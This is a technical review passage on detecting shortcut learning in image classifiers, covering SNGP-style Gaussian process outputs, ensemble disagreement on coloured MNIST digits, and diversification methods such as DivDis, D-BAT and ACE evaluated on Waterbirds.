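There appears to be no published test of the complete SNGP, DUE or DDU methods on decorrelated inputs. The closest is in *Pushing the Accuracy-Group Robustness Frontier with Introspective Self-play* (Liu, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2023), which has the same lead author as the SNGP paper. It uses SNGP's approximate GP as the output layer of residual networks, but apparently without spectral normalization.

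The first test had two classes of points in a plane, much like the features s and c in the worked example. Each class had a large cluster and a tiny cluster of fewer than five points that broke the usual correlation. After ordinary training, an ensemble of ten networks had low variance along the boundary between the classes, even where there were no training points. The networks had stretched the features across the boundary and compressed them along it, so the tiny clusters hardly stood out from the large ones. The problem was worse in the individual networks.

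Liu and colleagues then trained the networks to also predict whether a point belonged to an underrepresented group, which they call introspective training. The decision boundary hardly changed, but the variance became high in most regions without data, particularly near the tiny clusters.

A short proof explains why the second task helps. Its logit is β · h(x) plus a constant, where β is a vector of weights. After successful training, the difference between the logits of two inputs equals the difference D between their log-odds of belonging to an underrepresented group. Since β · (h(x) − h(x')) can be at most |β| times the distance between the features,

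|h(x) − h(x')| ≥ |D| / |β|

If the odds are 9 to 1 for one input and 1 to 9 for the other, |D| is 4.4. With |β| = 1 the features must be at least 4.4 units apart, but with |β| = 100 they need only be 0.044 apart. The proof therefore guarantees that the features retain the difference, but not that the difference has much effect on a distance computed from them. The method also needs some underrepresented examples in the training set, and either group labels or a way to estimate them.

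A second experiment was more favourable to ordinary training. The model predicted from census records whether someone had a high income, and the rare groups were women and Black people with high incomes. A program started with 2,500 labelled records out of 32,561 and chose 1,500 more to label in each of eight rounds. When it chose those with the highest GP variance, it found 79.1% of the people in the rare groups, compared with 47.5% for random selection. Introspective training with known group labels raised this to 90.7%.

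So ordinary features can contain enough information for a GP to find many rare cases. But a person can belong to one of these groups without any conflict between a shortcut and an intended feature, and the variance may have been high for other reasons. A census record also has far fewer irrelevant details than a photograph. A direct test would be to train SNGP, DUE and DDU on Waterbirds with every bird on its usual background, then measure how well each method separates landbirds on water from landbirds on land.

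## Disagreement between several networks on coloured digits

Ensembles did well at ranking errors on corrupted images, so they are an obvious candidate for revealing the conflict in a picture of a landbird on water. Separately trained networks might disagree about such a picture, but only if some learned to use the bird and others the background.

### Mutual information as a measure of disagreement

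The usual measure of how much an ensemble's networks disagree about one input is the mutual information:

disagreement = H(average prediction) − average of H(each network's prediction)

where H is the entropy. It is the measure of epistemic uncertainty from the coin example, and for a finite ensemble it is also called the Jensen–Shannon divergence. The table gives its value for three networks and three classes, with all entropies divided by their maximum, log 3.

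| Predictions of the three networks | Entropy of the average | Average entropy | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| All certain of the same class | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Two certain of one class, one certain of another | 0.58 | 0 | 0.58 |
| Each certain of a different class | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| All give each class a third | 1 | 1 | 0 |

In the last two rows the average prediction is the same, an even split, but only the third row contains any disagreement.

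### Uncoloured zeros

Wimmer and colleagues used this measure to study shortcuts. They grouped handwritten digits into three classes (1 to 3, 4 to 6, and 7 to 9) and trained ensembles of three small networks on 10,000 images. In one version of the data, the first class was red, the second green and the third blue. In another, the only colour clue was a single pixel in the top left corner. The shortcut appeared in 50%, 95% or 100% of the training images, and the rest stayed black and white. The test images were uncoloured zeros, which belong to none of the classes.

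The table describes the disagreement on the zeros and gives the ensemble's accuracy on uncoloured digits from 1 to 9 at the end of training. Guessing would score 33%.

| Training data | Disagreement on zeros | Accuracy without the shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| No shortcut | Spread over a wide range, seldom near the maximum | 97% |
| Colour, 50% of images | Small effect | 95% |
| Colour, 95% | Near the maximum | 67% |
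| Colour, 100% | Near the maximum | 41% |
| One pixel, 50% | Like no shortcut | 87% |
| One pixel, 95% | Raised, but less than with colour | 67% |
| One pixel, 100% | Raised at first, lower later in training | 68% |

With a strong colour shortcut, the three networks typically predicted three different classes, each with almost full confidence. Wimmer and colleagues report this for virtually all the zeros when every training image was coloured. But their charts cover only the 20% of predictions with the lowest confidence, and images on which the networks disagree are the most likely to be in that group.

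The zeros were equally unfamiliar to every ensemble, but disagreement would have been strong evidence of this after training with colour and weak evidence after training without it. So the level of disagreement depends on the training data as well as on the test image. It also depends on when training stops, since the networks trained with the one-pixel shortcut in every image agreed more in later epochs.

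Ensembles of five networks showed a similar tendency with colour. Five networks cannot divide evenly among three classes, so disagreement between fully confident networks could not exceed 0.96.

### A red seven

These results do not show that an ensemble would detect a conflict between colour and shape, because the experiment included no images in which the two conflict. An uncoloured zero has no colour that points to one class, and it has no correct label. The equivalent of a landbird on water would be a red 7, because its colour indicates the first class and its shape the third.

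If all three networks classify by colour, they will all put the red 7 in the first class with high confidence, and the disagreement will be 0. Wimmer and colleagues acknowledge that networks that learn the same shortcut need not disagree, and that disagreement can have other causes, such as ambiguous data.

The networks may even have disagreed about the zeros because they all followed colour. Greyscale images are usually stored with equal red, green and blue values. If these were, a white digit contains as much red as a red digit, as much green as a green one and as much blue as a blue one. A network that uses only colour would then have three equally strong signals, and small random differences in training would determine which one it followed. Three such networks could easily give three different answers without any of them using shape. The accuracy of 41% fits this explanation, because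 it is not far above guessing.

### Networks that learn the same rule

Suppose each training run has a chance p of producing a network that follows the shape, and otherwise produces one that follows the colour. The chance that three networks include at least one of each is

1 − p³ − (1 − p)³

This is 75% for p = 0.5 but only 14% for p = 0.05, and using ten networks raises the latter to only 40%. An ensemble is therefore a poor way to find a rule that training seldom selects.

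Available evidence suggests that p is often small. In *Diversify and Disambiguate*, Lee, Yao and Finn (2022) trained an ordinary ensemble of two networks on a version of Waterbirds in which every training bird was on its usual background. The ensemble's accuracy on the worst group was 34.8%. Using labelled images to pick the better of the two networks raised this only to 36.0%, so apparently neither had learned to rely on the bird.

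Separate networks can also agree by mixing features in the same way. Lee and colleagues found that networks trained independently on a simple task with three equally predictive inputs all used a roughly equal mix of the three. In the worked example with a shortcut feature s and an intended feature c, such networks would all base their answer on s + c. They would give a given landbird on water nearly the same logit gap, so they would mostly agree about it.

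*Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?* (2026) reports a similar result outside image classification. It found that separately trained networks for graph data had different weights but computed nearly the same function, and that they still agreed when the data shifted and their errors grew.

*Nothing to Disagree About* (Khan and Šiljak, 2026) studied three networks that used the same fixed image features to predict what happens when a simulated robot pushes a block. On a slippery floor, the error in the block's predicted position rose by a factor of 2.8, but disagreement between the networks fell by about a quarter. An alarm set to go off in 5% of normal runs went off in only 2% of the slippery ones. A change in lighting, which had no effect on the block's motion, raised disagreement more than any change in friction did.

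The features contained information about the slippery floor, but the networks didn't use the part that mattered, which was how the block had responded to earlier pushes. Khan and Šiljak conclude that a more diverse ensemble would not help. That goes somewhat beyond their experiment, which left the networks free to learn the same thing and did not test networks rewarded during training for differing.

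### Heads that answer independently

Lee and colleagues proposed such a reward. Their method, DivDis, trains one feature extractor with two or more output layers, called heads. It uses labelled training images and a second set of images without labels, drawn from the conditions in which the classifier will be used. The loss is

cross-entropy of every head on the labelled images + λ₁ × mutual information between the heads' answers on the unlabelled images + λ₂ × a penalty for unrealistic class proportions

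The last term stops a head from giving all the unlabelled images the same label.

Mutual information here measures how well one head's answers predict the other's over a whole set of images, and training makes it small. In the colour experiment, it instead measured how much an ensemble's predictions for one image disagreed.

Suppose the first head follows the background, and half of the unlabelled birds are on matching backgrounds. If the second head also follows the background, the mutual information between their answers is log 2, or 0.69. If it gives the opposite answer on every unlabelled image, the mutual information is still 0.69, because one answer still determines the other. If it follows the bird, the two answers are independent and the mutual information is 0. The loss is therefore lower for a head that uses a different feature than for one that always contradicts the first.

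To choose between the heads, the method then finds the unlabelled images on which they differ most, and a person labels a few of them, usually 16. On the version of Waterbirds with a perfect correlation, the chosen head reached 82.4% accuracy on the worst group, compared with 34.8% for the ordinary ensemble. DivDis with four labels also did better than retraining the last layer with 128, although DivDis also had the unlabelled images.

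This method can help even when ordinary training would discard the intended feature. The heads share a feature extractor that is still learning while they are trained to differ, so the loss can encourage the extractor to keep information about the bird. An ordinary distance score is computed after training, so it can't affect which features the extractor keeps.

### A second network that contradicts the first

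Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues (2022), in *Agree to Disagree*, developed a related method, D-BAT, which trains separate networks one after another. The first network is an ordinary classifier. The second has to fit the same labelled data, but it also pays a penalty for agreeing with the first on unlabelled images. For two classes, the penalty for an image is

−log(p₁(0) × p₂(1) + p₁(1) × p₂(0))

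where p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities that the two networks give to each class. Suppose the first network gives class 1 a probability of 0.99. The penalty is 3.92 if the second network does the same, 0.69 if it is undecided, and 0.02 if it gives class 0 a probability of 0.99.

Training a second network to disagree with the first on unlabelled images can uncover the intended feature. Suppose the first network classifies birds by their background. The second must still fit the training labels, so it classifies waterbirds on water as "waterbird" and landbirds on land as "landbird". If the unlabelled images show landbirds on water and waterbirds on land, it must also disagree with the first network by classifying them as "landbird" and "waterbird" respectively. The only rule that gives all four answers is to classify by the bird. Theorem 3.1 of Pagliardini and colleagues proves a version of this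 for two binary features, assuming the unlabelled data contain combinations of the features that were absent from training.

In the main experiment, each of the ten digits had its own colour in training, and the test digits had random colours. An ordinary network classified only 12.3% of the test digits correctly, so it was relying almost entirely on colour. The better of the two D-BAT networks classified 90.2% correctly.

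If one network is right on 12.3% of the images and the other on 90.2%, they must give different answers on at least 77.9% of them. Averaging their predictions would therefore produce high uncertainty on most digits whose colour and shape conflict, whereas a distance score may fail to flag them.

To test uncertainty on unfamiliar objects, Pagliardini and colleagues trained ensembles of four networks on five classes of CIFAR-10, used the other five classes as unlabelled data, and evaluated the ensembles on CIFAR-100. Ordinary ensembles gave many of the CIFAR-100 images a confidence above 0.9, while D-BAT ensembles gave most of them a confidence below 0.7. D-BAT was slightly less accurate on the familiar classes, at 91.2% compared with 92%.

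### How often the unlabelled data must break the correlation

Both methods need unlabelled images in which the shortcut and the intended feature indicate different labels, such as photographs of landbirds on water. These are easier to obtain than the labelled ones that last-layer retraining needs, but someone must still have collected them.

In *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification*, Benoit, Jiang and colleagues (2023) varied the share of unlabelled images on which the shortcut was wrong. Each image joined a handwritten digit to a photograph of a car or truck. D-BAT worked best when the shortcut was wrong on every unlabelled image, and DivDis when it was wrong on half of them. Accuracy fell by up to 30 percentage points at other shares. If the shortcut is right on every unlabelled image, neither method can be expected to beat guessing.

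The two losses explain the difference. When the shortcut is always wrong, a head that predicts from the bird always disagrees with a head that predicts from the background. Their mutual information is then at its maximum, so DivDis penalises the correct solution.

D-BAT works poorly when the shortcut is right too often. With the probabilities above, a second network that classifies by the bird has a penalty of 3.92 on each unlabelled image with a matching background and 0.02 on each of the others. If half the backgrounds match, its average penalty is 1.97, well above the 0.69 for a network that gives both classes a probability of 0.5. The correct rule has a lower penalty than that network only if fewer than about 17% of the backgrounds match.

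If a network can tell the unlabelled images from the labelled ones, it can take the easier option of fitting the labels on one set and giving uncertain predictions on the other, without learning anything new about birds. Pagliardini and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, noting that a badly chosen unlabelled set can introduce another shortcut.

Benoit and colleagues also found that the results depend heavily on the network and its pretraining. Replacing the best choice with the second best lowered accuracy by 10 to 20 percentage points, and training more than two networks or heads did not make up for the loss. With one pretrained network on Waterbirds, D-BAT's worst-group accuracy was 57.1% with either two or five hypotheses. They prove that many classifiers can each disagree with all the others on at least half of the inputs while none does better than guessing. Disagreement alone is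 therefore not enough to lead to the intended feature, which must also be reasonably easy for the network to learn.

### Disagreeing on only some of the images

Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues (2025), in *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement*, tried to make the method less sensitive to the unlabelled data. The user specifies a minimum share of unlabelled images on which the features conflict. With 1,000 images and a minimum of 10%, ACE picks the 100 on which its heads are most likely to disagree and trains the heads to disagree more confidently on those images. It does not train them to disagree on the other 900, so they can still agree about ordinary waterbirds on water.

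The table shows results on the usual version of Waterbirds, in which the correlation is not quite perfect. The last column gives the accuracy of one of the heads at identifying the background.

| Method | Worst-group accuracy for birds | Accuracy for backgrounds |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 51.1% | 63.1% |
| D-BAT | 33.1% | 68.7% |
| DivDis | 67.7% | 72.9% |
| ACE, minimum of 10% | 53.9% | 74.0% |
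| ACE, minimum of 50% | 70.9% | 90.7% |

ACE's lead over DivDis in the first column is small compared with the variation between runs. The second column may matter more for a warning, because if one head reliably follows the bird and the other the background, their disagreement probably means that the bird and background conflict. A head that mixes both features gives a less informative signal.

The minimum still has to be roughly right. A setting of 50% did badly when the true share was lower, and 10% lost accuracy as the true share rose. Daniels and colleagues can estimate the share from the loss on held-out data, but they chose the cutoff for this estimate using the correct answers. They also warn that heads may learn to disagree about unrelated features. For example, if some of the unlabelled photographs were taken at dusk, two heads could disagree based on brightness and flag birds that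 both the intended rule and the shortcut classify correctly.

The loss functions are another weak point. Training cannot directly maximise the number of images on which two classifiers give different answers, because that number changes in jumps, so it uses a smooth substitute. Marchant, Cullen and colleagues (2025) proved in *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates* that two common substitutes can reach their best value without producing the most disagreement. Their replacement found more disagreement in almost 80% of the cases they tested. Their proof concerns losses from two other papers, but they note that optimising D-BAT's loss is not guaranteed to maximise disagreement either.

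*Multi-Hypothesis Test-Time Adaptation to Mitigate Underspecification* (Shamsi, Guo and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea after deployment, when a classifier adapts to unlabelled test images by making its predictions more confident. Five runs of an existing method ended with almost the same average entropy, between 0.241 and 0.249, but their accuracies ranged from 32.9% to 45.1%. The paper's method adapts several copies of the classifier at once and encourages them to differ. It averages their predictions, which improves accuracy by 1 to 4 percentage points in most tests, but does not use their disagreement as a warning.

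### Disagreement without a second dataset

Some newer methods avoid collecting unlabelled data. Rubinstein and Scimeca (2024), in *Scalable Ensemble Diversification for OOD Generalization and Detection*, encourage networks to disagree on training images that are hard to classify, which makes the approach practical for ImageNet. *Breaking Diversity Collapse in Spiking Pseudo-Ensembles for Efficient OOD Detection* (2026) blurs about 30% of the training images and rewards several heads for disagreeing on them, measured by the same Jensen–Shannon divergence as for the zeros.

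Both can make an ensemble more varied, and Rubinstein and Scimeca report better detection of unfamiliar images than many existing methods. They may help less when a shortcut works on every training image. If every training waterbird is on water, the hard-to-classify and blurred waterbirds are too. The heads could disagree about all of these images and still all mistake a sparrow for a waterbird in a sharp photograph taken in front of a lake.
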